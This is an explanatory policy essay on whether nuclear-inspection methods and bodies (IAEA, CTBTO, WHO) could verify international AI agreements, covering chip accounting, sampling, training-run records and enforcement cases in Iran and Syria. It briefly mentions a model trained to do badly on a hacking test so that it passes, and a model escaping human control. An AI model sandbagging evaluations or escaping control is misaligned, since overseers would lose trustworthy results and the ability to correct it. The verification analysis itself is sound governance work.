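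That error can be large enough to hide the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. A hypothetical plant might start the year with 200 kg of plutonium, separate another 8,000 kg and ship out 7,900 kg. It should then have 300 kg, but it measures 290 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance. On 8,000 kg that is 80 kg, so the missing 10 kg could be theft or just measurement error. Inspectors at such plants therefore can't rely on the annual balance alone.

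The IAEA measures its success against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. According to Baker, critics say the true amounts could be two to eight times smaller. How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The usual interval between checks is one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

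The IAEA also compares the accounts with other evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news stories, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Inconsistencies between the streams are often the first sign of trouble. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation therapy rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor.

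The IAEA relies heavily on tips from governments. Baker looked at the four countries where the agency had investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look, and in Iraq it was using special powers after the Gulf War. Ordinary safeguards did not lead inspectors to the facilities in any of the four countries. An AI agreement that copied only the IAEA's own methods would therefore lack the outside intelligence that the agency depends on.

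### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Baker therefore expects chips to be the most practical thing to track, since the other inputs to AI progress, algorithms and data, are much harder to follow.

As an illustration, suppose two states agree that nobody may carry out a training run of 10^26 operations without approval, which is the size at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. Suppose too that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and developers get 40% of that speed in practice. One chip then performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19, operations a day. The run would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

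Suppose one of the states starts the year with 900,000 declared chips, buys 150,000 and scraps 50,000. It should then have one million, but inspectors find 990,000, so 10,000 chips, or 1%, are unaccounted for. Completing the forbidden run with only those chips would take about 290 days. If inspectors took stock every three months, they would notice the loss with about 200 days left to find the chips.

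The same arithmetic gives an equivalent of the significant quantity for chips. A cheater would have to hide about 7,900 chips to finish the run within a year. This number depends heavily on the type of chip and the size of the run.

| Speed of each chip (operations a second) | Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Time needed with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 290 days |
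| 5 × 10^15 | 10^26 | 6,400 | 58 days |
| 10^15 | 10^27 | 320,000 | about 8 years |
| 5 × 10^15 | 10^27 | 64,000 | 580 days |

If chips were five times as fast, the cheat could finish between two quarterly inspections. A higher limit makes the inspectors' job easier, because breaking it would take more missing chips. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so the limit might have to come down. The IAEA can keep the same significant quantity for decades because the physics of plutonium doesn't change, while an AI inspectorate would have to keep recalculating its equivalent.

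Distributed training, in which developers split a run between several sites, makes hidden chips harder to find. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 chips in one building use 14 megawatts, enough that an analyst might notice the site in satellite images or electricity records. Spread over twenty sites, they use 0.7 megawatts at each, no more than an ordinary factory might. But slow connections between the sites delay the run. If they halve the chips' useful speed, a 290-day run takes 580 days, though better software would recover some of the lost time.

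Inspectors would not need to examine all million chips to discover that some had gone. They could pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. Baker adapts a formula for this from the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit:

chips to check = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the cheating, M is the number of missing chips and N is the number declared. If 10,000 of a million declared chips are missing, inspectors need to check only about 230 for a 90% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. If 1,000 are missing, they need to check about 2,300.

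Chip inspections work only if inspectors can recognise a real chip. The IAEA's list of known tricks includes dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection. Both tricks would also work with chips, so each chip would need an identifier that is very hard to fake.

A random sample from a list also can't reveal chips that the state left off it. Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips, and nobody has a full register of where they are, so the opening stock in the equation would be a guess.

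Baker sketches a system to close some of these gaps. Monitors would keep a permanent watch at the gates of chip factories, much as American inspectors did at the missile plant in Votkinsk. Instruments on the production machines would record output, and inspectors would watch operators destroy old chips. Governments would look for secret data centres using satellites, records of equipment purchases, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips, nearly all with a precedent in nuclear arms control.

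The inspection workload looks manageable on Baker's rough estimates. Even with 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. For comparison, the IAEA checks about 140,000 inventory items and 25,000 seals a year.

### Which of the IAEA's tools could people use now?

All this arithmetic depends on companies handing over a list of their chips, and Krawec doubts that they will soon. She looked for an AI equivalent to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She then judged how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how long it would take. She rates the inventory list low for feasibility. Data-centre operators would have to send a confidential list of their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment to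 a central authority. No such authority exists, and it would need the legal power to demand the list.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. The IAEA invites states to report more than they must, for example on exports of uranium ore concentrate, or to report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec suggests that they add incident reports and the results of outside audits. The likeness is weaker than it seems, though, because states' voluntary reports supplement compulsory ones, which inspectors can check, and AI developers would have no compulsory reports to supplement.

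Krawec gives her only high rating to the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database of news, government publications, journal articles and social media posts. The system gathers these twice a day and tags them by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. A similar database for AI could cover model releases, patents, chip shipments and company announcements. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

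The more feasible Krawec rates a tool, the less it seems likely to reveal about a determined cheat. A database of public information might find the 10,000 missing chips if somebody was careless or talked, whereas an inventory with random checks would very probably show that they were gone. Krawec doesn't claim that the easiest tool is the most powerful, but her ratings do mean that most of the parts of safeguards that people could copy this year need no inspectors.

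The database also adds little to the case for funding nuclear work, because it is only a template. But Krawec has given talks on open-source analysis for safeguards, so her paper is a small example of a specialist applying her knowledge to AI governance.

For the longer term, she recommends an international research initiative on AI verification, perhaps within an existing body such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. This would be much easier to set up than a treaty organisation and could start work on the technical standards that any inspectorate would need.

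### Baker's argument from arms control

Baker is more hopeful than Krawec about compulsory inspection, at least as something to prepare for. States have given several reasons for resisting nuclear inspectors, including spying, cost, disruption, and the risk of giving outsiders unprecedented powers. Baker expects the same objections to AI inspections and looks for a nuclear agreement in which states faced each one and accepted inspections anyway.

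Nuclear inspections usually offer a precedent for the problems that checking an AI agreement would raise. Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. They may not want inspectors near their trade secrets, but states let IAEA cameras and staff work close to sensitive centrifuge designs. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their shape. AI inspection has no precedent of its own, but the IAEA began by inspecting only research reactors and took decades to reach its present powers.

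Baker concludes that the main foreseeable problems with AI inspections would be no worse than ones arms controllers have handled, provided that engineers and governments prepare first. Engineers need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend once the political will exists.

The evidence that nuclear inspections work is stronger than their reputation after Iraq might suggest. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest system in each field: the IAEA's safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the later US-Russian missile treaties, and the network that monitors for nuclear tests, which detected all six of North Korea's. Baker also found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full safeguards. The older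 safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria as well as Iraq.

Few states have tested the strongest inspection systems. Baker counts only Iran as having pursued weapons with the Additional Protocol in place, and Iran denies that it did. Good inspections may have deterred the others, or the states that accepted them may not have wanted to cheat. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with the protocol, as the EU noted in a statement to the agency's board.

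Baker calls a problem manageable if some nuclear agreement coped with one at least as hard, but the examples come from different agreements. Two rivals with similar arsenals accepted inspections of their most secret weapons, and a large group of mostly non-nuclear states accepted costly inspections of a civilian industry. An AI agreement might have to combine both kinds of inspection, with private companies owning most of the secrets, which could be much harder than either problem alone. Baker also concedes that governments currently give AI security a lower priority than nuclear security, and so would probably accept less expense and intrusion. Baker's report predates the current alarm about AI, and Baker wrote most of it as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, which had an interest in how such rules might look.

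### What still has to be invented

Nuclear inspectors often need to know only that material hasn't moved, because a fuel rod in a sealed container isn't being made into a bomb. But someone can use a chip to break an AI agreement without removing it from its rack. AI inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips had been used for, and nuclear safeguards offer little help with that.

Baker relies on a scheme that Shavit published in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep detailed records of every large training run. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot fitted a run the developer had declared. This works only if the chip's owner cannot switch off or forge the snapshots, even with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Developers also need a way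 to prove that their records are genuine without revealing the model or its training data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and four colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work, so that the failure of one would not ruin the whole system. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a capable attacker. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner. Nuclear experience is probably most useful for these methods, because inspectors have long practice in interviewing staff and spotting cover stories.

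Even a perfect record of a training run would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with inspections under the INF Treaty. American inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so engineers built a detector that could distinguish them by the neutrons from their warheads. Both sides could accept the answer because it came from a physical measurement that any trained person could repeat. No such instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal structure, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

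If an agreement limits only the size of training runs, inspectors can check it with chip counts and usage records. But one of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model becomes too good at hacking. To check that, inspectors would need a test that both governments trusted and that a developer could not rig, for example by training the model to do badly on it.

Nuclear inspectors also benefit from radiation. They can wipe a cloth over a surface and find uranium particles years after the equipment is gone. They found such particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. In 1992 their measurements showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Chips emit no radiation, and an empty server room gives little sign of what the servers computed. A working data centre does use a lot of electricity and give off heat, and Krawec suggests research into monitoring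 it with satellite radar and thermal images.

The most serious difference is that people can copy a trained model. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are stored in an ordinary computer file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Stealing plutonium reduces the closing stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounting equation gives zero however many copies exist. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training therefore have to catch a violation before the training run finishes.

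### What happens when inspectors find something

The NPT sets no penalties. According to Baker, the IAEA can withdraw technical help, ask for its equipment back or suspend a member's privileges. In serious cases it reports the state to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide what to do.

Nuclear inspection methods achieved very little in Syria. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. The agency never used its power to demand a special inspection. Its board referred Syria to the Security Council in June 2011, but the Council took no action. By then Syria was sliding into civil war. A Syrian government promised to open the remaining suspected sites only in June 2025, after a rebellion had overthrown President Assad.

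Other governments have tried much harder to enforce the rules in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that inspectors have never visited the plant and cannot confirm exactly where it is.

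Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025). By mid-November 2026, Iran had kept the agency's inspectors out of the main sites for more than sixteen months. The inspectors had known the size of the stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram, and they lost track of it because they could no longer visit, not because their accounting failed.

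Governments tried several remedies. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran through the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal, a mechanism designed so that no veto could block it. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, according to an IAEA (2025) statement, but the United States complained in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA board that Iran still sent no reports on its uranium stocks. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June a memorandum between the United States and Iran gave the IAEA the job of supervising Iran's nuclear commitments, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that "in order to supervise, we need to inspect", as Tastan Sevinc (2026) reported. No inspections followed except a visit to the Bushehr power plant in September.

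The board referred Iran to the Security Council that same month. In November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (see Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, answered that inspectors would stay out until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that he suspected the request was really meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked.

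His suspicion may be unfair, but other governments will have noticed that the bombs fell on sites Iran had declared. A state that declares its data centres might be giving a rival a list of targets. Baker judged in 2023 that states could live with this risk because they had accepted it for their nuclear plants, but Iran's experience makes that harder to assume.

The OPCW's dealings with Russia show how little an inspectorate can do about a major power. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but it had no mandate then to say who was responsible. In April the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment beside its headquarters. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, the organisation again confirmed the type of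 poison. It discussed a visit with Moscow, but they could not agree on the terms. Dozens of states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with questions of its own, but none of those states demanded a challenge inspection.

OPCW members imposed one small penalty in November 2023, when they declined to re-elect Russia to the organisation's council, where it had always held a seat. A year later the OPCW found riot-control gas, which the convention bans in warfare, in samples from a Ukrainian trench. Russia denies using it. National governments imposed the heavier punishments, such as expelling more than a hundred Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning, and relied largely on British intelligence about who was to blame.

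An AI agreement would mainly restrict the United States and China, and the UN could not punish either of them because each can veto any Security Council resolution. The American and Soviet governments had the same problem with their missile treaties, and dealt with it by letting either side leave and build the banned weapon if it caught the other cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, and it withdrew in 2019. A government relying on this remedy therefore most needs inspectors to give it enough warning to respond. In the chip example, it would have about 200 days with the slower chips but might have none with the faster ones.

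## Could the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO take on AI?

If an international agreement requires people to count chips or test models, some organisation will have to employ them. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may want governments to give the IAEA itself new work or to found a separate organisation that resembles it, and public statements often leave this open. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres wanted governments to regulate AI the way they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW until 2018, wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Either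 kind of institution would fit both statements.

Giving AI work to an existing body is the only option that would use the staff and legal powers that nuclear and pandemic budgets already pay for. Whether a body can accept this work depends on its founding treaty, who must agree to a change, and its funding and staff.

| | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Peaceful use of atomic energy, and checks against military use | Preparing to verify a ban on nuclear tests | Health |
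| Votes needed to amend the founding treaty | Two-thirds of the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of members | A majority of parties with none against, once the treaty is in force | Two-thirds of the Health Assembly, then acceptance by two-thirds of members |
| Yearly budget | Over €400 million | About $130 million | About $2.1 billion |
| Staff | About 2,500 | About 300 | About 7,000, after recent cuts |
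| United States | Member, pays about a quarter of the budget | Signed the treaty but has not ratified it | Left in January 2026 |

### The IAEA

The IAEA's statute deals with atomic energy and gives the agency no general power over dangerous technology. One clause lets the agency apply safeguards to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement if the parties ask, but it describes safeguards as checks on nuclear materials, equipment and facilities. The United States and China therefore could not use it to send IAEA inspectors into each other's data centres.

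Members could amend the IAEA's statute, and no state has a veto. An amendment binds every member once two-thirds have accepted it, although a member that objects may leave. In October 1999 the General Conference approved expanding the agency's board from 35 seats to 43. Twenty-seven years later, only about half the required number of governments have accepted the change. An amendment on AI would be much more controversial.

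Even a successful amendment wouldn't get inspectors into a laboratory. The United States and China would each have to negotiate a new inspection agreement, because their existing ones cover only nuclear material.

The IAEA has taken on a good deal of work that its founders did not plan, in at least two cases without needing to amend its statute. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted two conventions that gave the agency tasks in a nuclear emergency. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, its board approved a programme to help states protect nuclear material from terrorists, funded mostly by voluntary contributions from members.

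A determined director general can also act before the members have decided anything. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* (2026), Rafael Grossi of the IAEA described doing this in Ukraine. After Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in 2022, he spent five or six months negotiating with both governments, and on 1 September he arrived with a team that stayed. The agency has since rotated its staff there about 35 times. Grossi said he "would be still waiting for an approval" if he had asked the board for permission first.

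All this new work concerned nuclear plants or material. Testing a language model for hacking skills involves neither, so a director general would have trouble finding any clause to justify the expense of sending staff to do it.

The IAEA's own use of AI has a firmer legal basis. Its safeguards agreements require it to "take full account of technological developments", and its report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) cites those words as the basis for its AI projects. The report summarises a workshop in Vienna in January 2025, where 30 outside experts advised the safeguards department. AI already helps the department's analysts pick out relevant news and review surveillance footage. The experts suggested trying models that could detect unexpected movements of nuclear material on camera or predict camera failures. They also thought small, simple models would often do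 better than large general ones.

The department does not let AI recommend a conclusion about whether a state is complying. Language models invent plausible answers, and a false accusation could do a lot of damage. The report also lists limited computing equipment and resources among the agency's constraints. Five governments helped pay for the three-day workshop, so inspecting the companies that build AI would need much more funding.

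In December 2025 the IAEA held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. It covered nuclear electricity for data centres and the use of AI to build and run reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. The agency may well work near AI developers as a result. If a technology company builds a reactor beside its data centre, an IAEA inspector could check the fuel but would have no right to inspect the servers.

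Nuclear security is probably where the IAEA could do most about frontier AI without new powers. AI developers and nuclear security experts met online twice, in July and October 2025, to discuss how a frontier model might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a power plant. Sarah Case Lackner, a former IAEA nuclear security officer, and Zaheed Kara, an AI safety researcher, report on the meetings in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025).

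The participants expected AI to help attackers mostly before an attack, in choosing a target and planning. Licence applications, environmental assessments and court cases contain much public information about nuclear plants. Most attackers could not read it all, but a model could combine it and perhaps guess what the blacked-out passages say. Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can sift documents too.

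AI developers can block some of these uses, but anyone can remove the protections from a model whose weights are public. Case Lackner and Kara therefore expect most of the burden to fall on the people who protect nuclear plants. The IAEA already publishes security guidance for them and could revise it to cover attackers who use AI.

They also found that the two communities had had little contact and few people know both fields. Their main recommendation is regular informal meetings, perhaps organised by civil society groups. The workshops were funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that might prefer informal meetings to regulation. The recommendation is still sensible, because nuclear regulators can't plan for AI abilities they haven't heard of.

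### The test-ban organisation

The CTBTO has less legal room than the IAEA to take on AI. Its treaty can't enter into force until 44 specified states have ratified it, and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty can't be amended until it is in force, and even then a single vote against would defeat any amendment. The signatories created the CTBTO's preparatory commission by a resolution in November 1996, and in the meantime they could give the commission extra tasks by another decision. But they normally work by consensus, so one determined government could hold up any proposal it opposed.

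The commission's monitoring network will have 321 stations when it is complete, and most already work. The full network will include 170 stations that measure shaking in the ground, 11 that listen for sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 that collect radioactive particles. Sixteen laboratories will also analyse samples. The stations send their data to Vienna, and the commission makes it available to all signatories.

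The signatories have already found a valuable new use for this network in tsunami warning. The stations recorded the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which killed about 230,000 people, but the commission had no arrangement for passing live data to tsunami warning centres. In March 2005 the signatories agreed to try this, and in November 2006 they approved permanent arrangements. Japan signed the first agreement in 2008, and about twenty countries now have one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the radioactivity stations tracked the plume across the Pacific, and the commission shared its findings with the IAEA and the WHO.

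The decision on tsunamis took less than three months because it required very little of anyone. The stations were already recording the undersea earthquake data that the warning centres needed, and no government had to admit an inspector or reveal a secret.

AI produces no signal comparable to a nuclear test for the CTBTO's monitoring stations to record. The commission could perhaps pass on reports of AI incidents, since it already sends technical data to nearly 190 governments, whatever their relations with one another. But another organisation could do that with ordinary computers, and the treaty's signatories would have to agree that the work was related to nuclear tests.

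The commission does use software related to AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist better known for his warnings about advanced AI, worked with colleagues on a program that helps the commission's analysts decide which signals come from real events, so in this case expertise moved from AI to arms control.

The CTBTO's preparatory commission may be more useful to AI governance as a template than for its monitoring network. It has hired staff, built stations and detected North Korea's nuclear tests, all for a treaty that has not taken effect in thirty years. States that agreed in principle on AI inspections could set up a similar commission as soon as they signed a treaty, and it could test inspection methods while their parliaments debated ratification. They would also have to accept the risk that ratification is never completed.

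### The WHO

The WHO's constitution defines health very broadly, and almost anything can affect health, but the International Court of Justice has set a limit on the organisation's mandate. In 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, asked the court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law. In July 1996 the court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It held that states give an international organisation limited powers for a particular purpose. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but the court reasoned that those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was legal, so the question of legality was outside the WHO's mandate.

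By the same reasoning, the WHO could advise on how chatbots affect mental health, or on AI models that might help someone design a pathogen. But it could hardly limit training runs on the grounds that a model might escape human control, even though such an escape might kill a great many people.

Unlike the IAEA, the WHO can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. Its Assembly can pass them by a simple majority, but only on a short list of subjects, which includes standards for diagnostic procedures and for the safety of medicines and similar products. A binding standard for software that reads X-rays would arguably fit this list, so the WHO could adopt one without changing its constitution.

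The WHO has so far preferred to give non-binding advice on AI. It published six ethical principles for AI in health in 2021 and considerations for regulators in 2023. In January 2024 it issued more than 40 recommendations on large models that handle text, images and other data, including that models be independently audited after release.

The WHO is also short of money, mainly because the United States, its largest donor, has left. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. For 2026 and 2027, the WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than it had first proposed, and it planned to lose more than 2,300 of its roughly 9,400 posts.

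The withdrawal matters more for AI than for most of the WHO's work. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures reported in iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*. No regulation the Assembly adopts would bind the country with most of that computing power. Other members could still bar American companies from selling them medical AI that fell below the standard. That might be enough for hospital software, but it would not restrict a model kept in a laboratory in California.

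The Pandemic Agreement suggests that the WHO's members are slow to write new law, even about health and straight after a pandemic. They decided to negotiate it in December 2021 and adopted the text in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. Countries could not sign it then because they had not agreed an annex on the terms for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, including what they would get in return. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. The World Health Assembly set May 2026 as the target for the annex, almost four and a half years after it launched the talks. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

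### Grossi's preference for working with companies

RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi opposes global control of artificial intelligence", 2026) reports that Grossi said in July 2026 he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that the world of algorithms is too complex for anyone to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how one could put it all "in one bag" and pretend to govern it. He wanted a practical approach with some common criteria, and said it was also very important to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, to obtain certain minimum guarantees.

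His quoted words in RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, are milder than the headline. Common criteria and minimum guarantees would be a modest form of governance. They also fit his remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations in the spring, when he praised international agencies that provide a clearly defined service, such as those for aviation, shipping and telecommunications. He noted that some people now wanted a similar agency for AI, and said that the trouble starts when an institution's mandate is broad enough for states to interpret it differently.

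Grossi also had a personal reason for caution. He was running for UN secretary-general, and the United States, China or Russia could each have vetoed him, so it was a poor time to suggest inspecting their laboratories. His caution doesn't seem to have helped his candidacy. In the Security Council's tenth informal poll, eight members discouraged it, including three with a veto, and seven encouraged it, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. His complaint about complexity may still be sincere, and it deserves weight because he runs the inspectorate that others want to copy.

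Rosatom is an awkward example, though, because the Russian state owns it and its guarantees are therefore close to a government's. In the longer RIA Novosti interview, *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026), Grossi also explained that his agency deals mainly with the Iranian government over Iran's Bushehr power plant. Rosatom helps to run the plant, but the IAEA only inspects it, and for that it needs Iran's consent. Cooperation with a company helps with technical questions but does not replace the consent of the state where the plant stands.

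The WHO has a better precedent for dealing with companies directly. In 2011 the Health Assembly adopted a framework on pandemic influenza through an ordinary resolution rather than a treaty. Under it, the WHO signs contracts with vaccine manufacturers that want flu viruses from its network of laboratories. In return the companies promise, for example, to reserve a share of their future pandemic vaccines. Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year towards preparedness.

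These contracts bind the companies because the WHO's network has information about new flu viruses that they need to make vaccines. An AI body would have much less to offer. Accascina thinks that AI laboratories would want a safety certificate that governments everywhere accepted, and protection from a patchwork of national rules. Both would benefit them commercially, but a company can train and sell a model without either.

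### Proposals for a new agency

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority like the IAEA for AI. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, it would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. It would leave individual countries to handle the issues that should be theirs. That June, Guterres said he also favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA.

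The proposals of 2026 are mostly less specific. Over the summer Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a global standards body, Bill Gates called for a new global organisation, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the US government to lead on shared standards. Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September mentioned AI. Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, which is usually a treaty that sets general principles and leaves the details for later. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting, while Britain suggested global principles. The declaration led by Norway and Finland asks states to build on existing mechanisms and to explore whether they also need a new institution.

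Guterres now asks for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, but leaves open who would provide it, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. His term ends on 31 December, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council had not agreed on a successor as of early December. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI on 15 December to build support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

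None of the proposals has American backing. In September Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The agreement he had company executives sign later that month relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, also thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. He told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that verification is practically impossible because advanced work is secret and the technology spreads quickly into many other systems. His claim is overstated for large training runs but fair for copies of a finished model.

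Regroup Playbook prefers a different template, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). When more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree rules for air travel, the United States wanted open competition and Britain wanted an authority to allot routes and set fares. They never fully settled this and left it to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on shared standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO was established in April 1947. It writes the standards, and national regulators enforce them. An AI version would similarly deal with safety and leave disputes over chips and export controls to smaller groups.

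This is close to what Grossi seems to want, and it avoids sending foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Politics aside, it has the weakness that researchers still disagree about how to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, so an AI body might have few standards to write in its first years. The negotiators in Chicago could agree on weather reports because everybody knew what bad weather was. Airlines also need foreign governments to let their aircraft land, whereas an AI company can reach many foreign customers over the internet.

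### Which tasks would need a new treaty

| Task | Possible body | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on protecting nuclear plants from attackers who use AI | IAEA | Its normal procedure for guidance |
| Safety standards for AI in reactors | IAEA | Its normal procedure for standards |
| Advice on AI models that could help design pathogens | WHO | Money and outside experts |
| Binding standards for AI that diagnoses disease | WHO | A majority vote, with an opt-out for each member |
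| Passing on reports of AI incidents | CTBTO | Consensus, and a generous reading of its purpose |
| Testing frontier models with their developers' consent | A new UN unit | A General Assembly resolution and agreements with companies |
| Compulsory inspection of data centres or training runs | Any | A new treaty |

Existing bodies can take on AI fairly easily where it affects the dangers they already deal with. If AI made it much easier to design a pathogen, for example, the WHO's advice might save many lives. But such work covers only a small part of what people want from AI governance, and none of it would restrain a company training a dangerous model.

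Extending the IAEA's mandate to cover compulsory inspection of AI would probably be no quicker than creating a new body. States would need a treaty on AI either way, but if they chose the IAEA, they would also have to amend its statute, and the last attempt to do that has been pending since 1999. States created the IAEA in four years and ICAO in less than three. A new body could also leave out states that have no interest in an agreement, whereas about 120 governments would have to accept an amendment to the IAEA's statute, and most of them have no frontier AI.

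The IAEA could still help a new body in smaller ways, such as by lending it staff or training its first inspectors. This would use the IAEA's practical experience, and governments have arranged such help before without amending any treaty.

Accascina's evaluation unit is the most ambitious of the tasks that governments could start without a treaty. He complains that the UN deals only with the "demand side" of AI, meaning its effects on the people who receive it. He would create the unit through UN80, the current reform of the UN secretariat. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, can set up such a body by a vote, as it did with the scientific panel. Paying for it would be harder. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that the UN could barely pay its staff.

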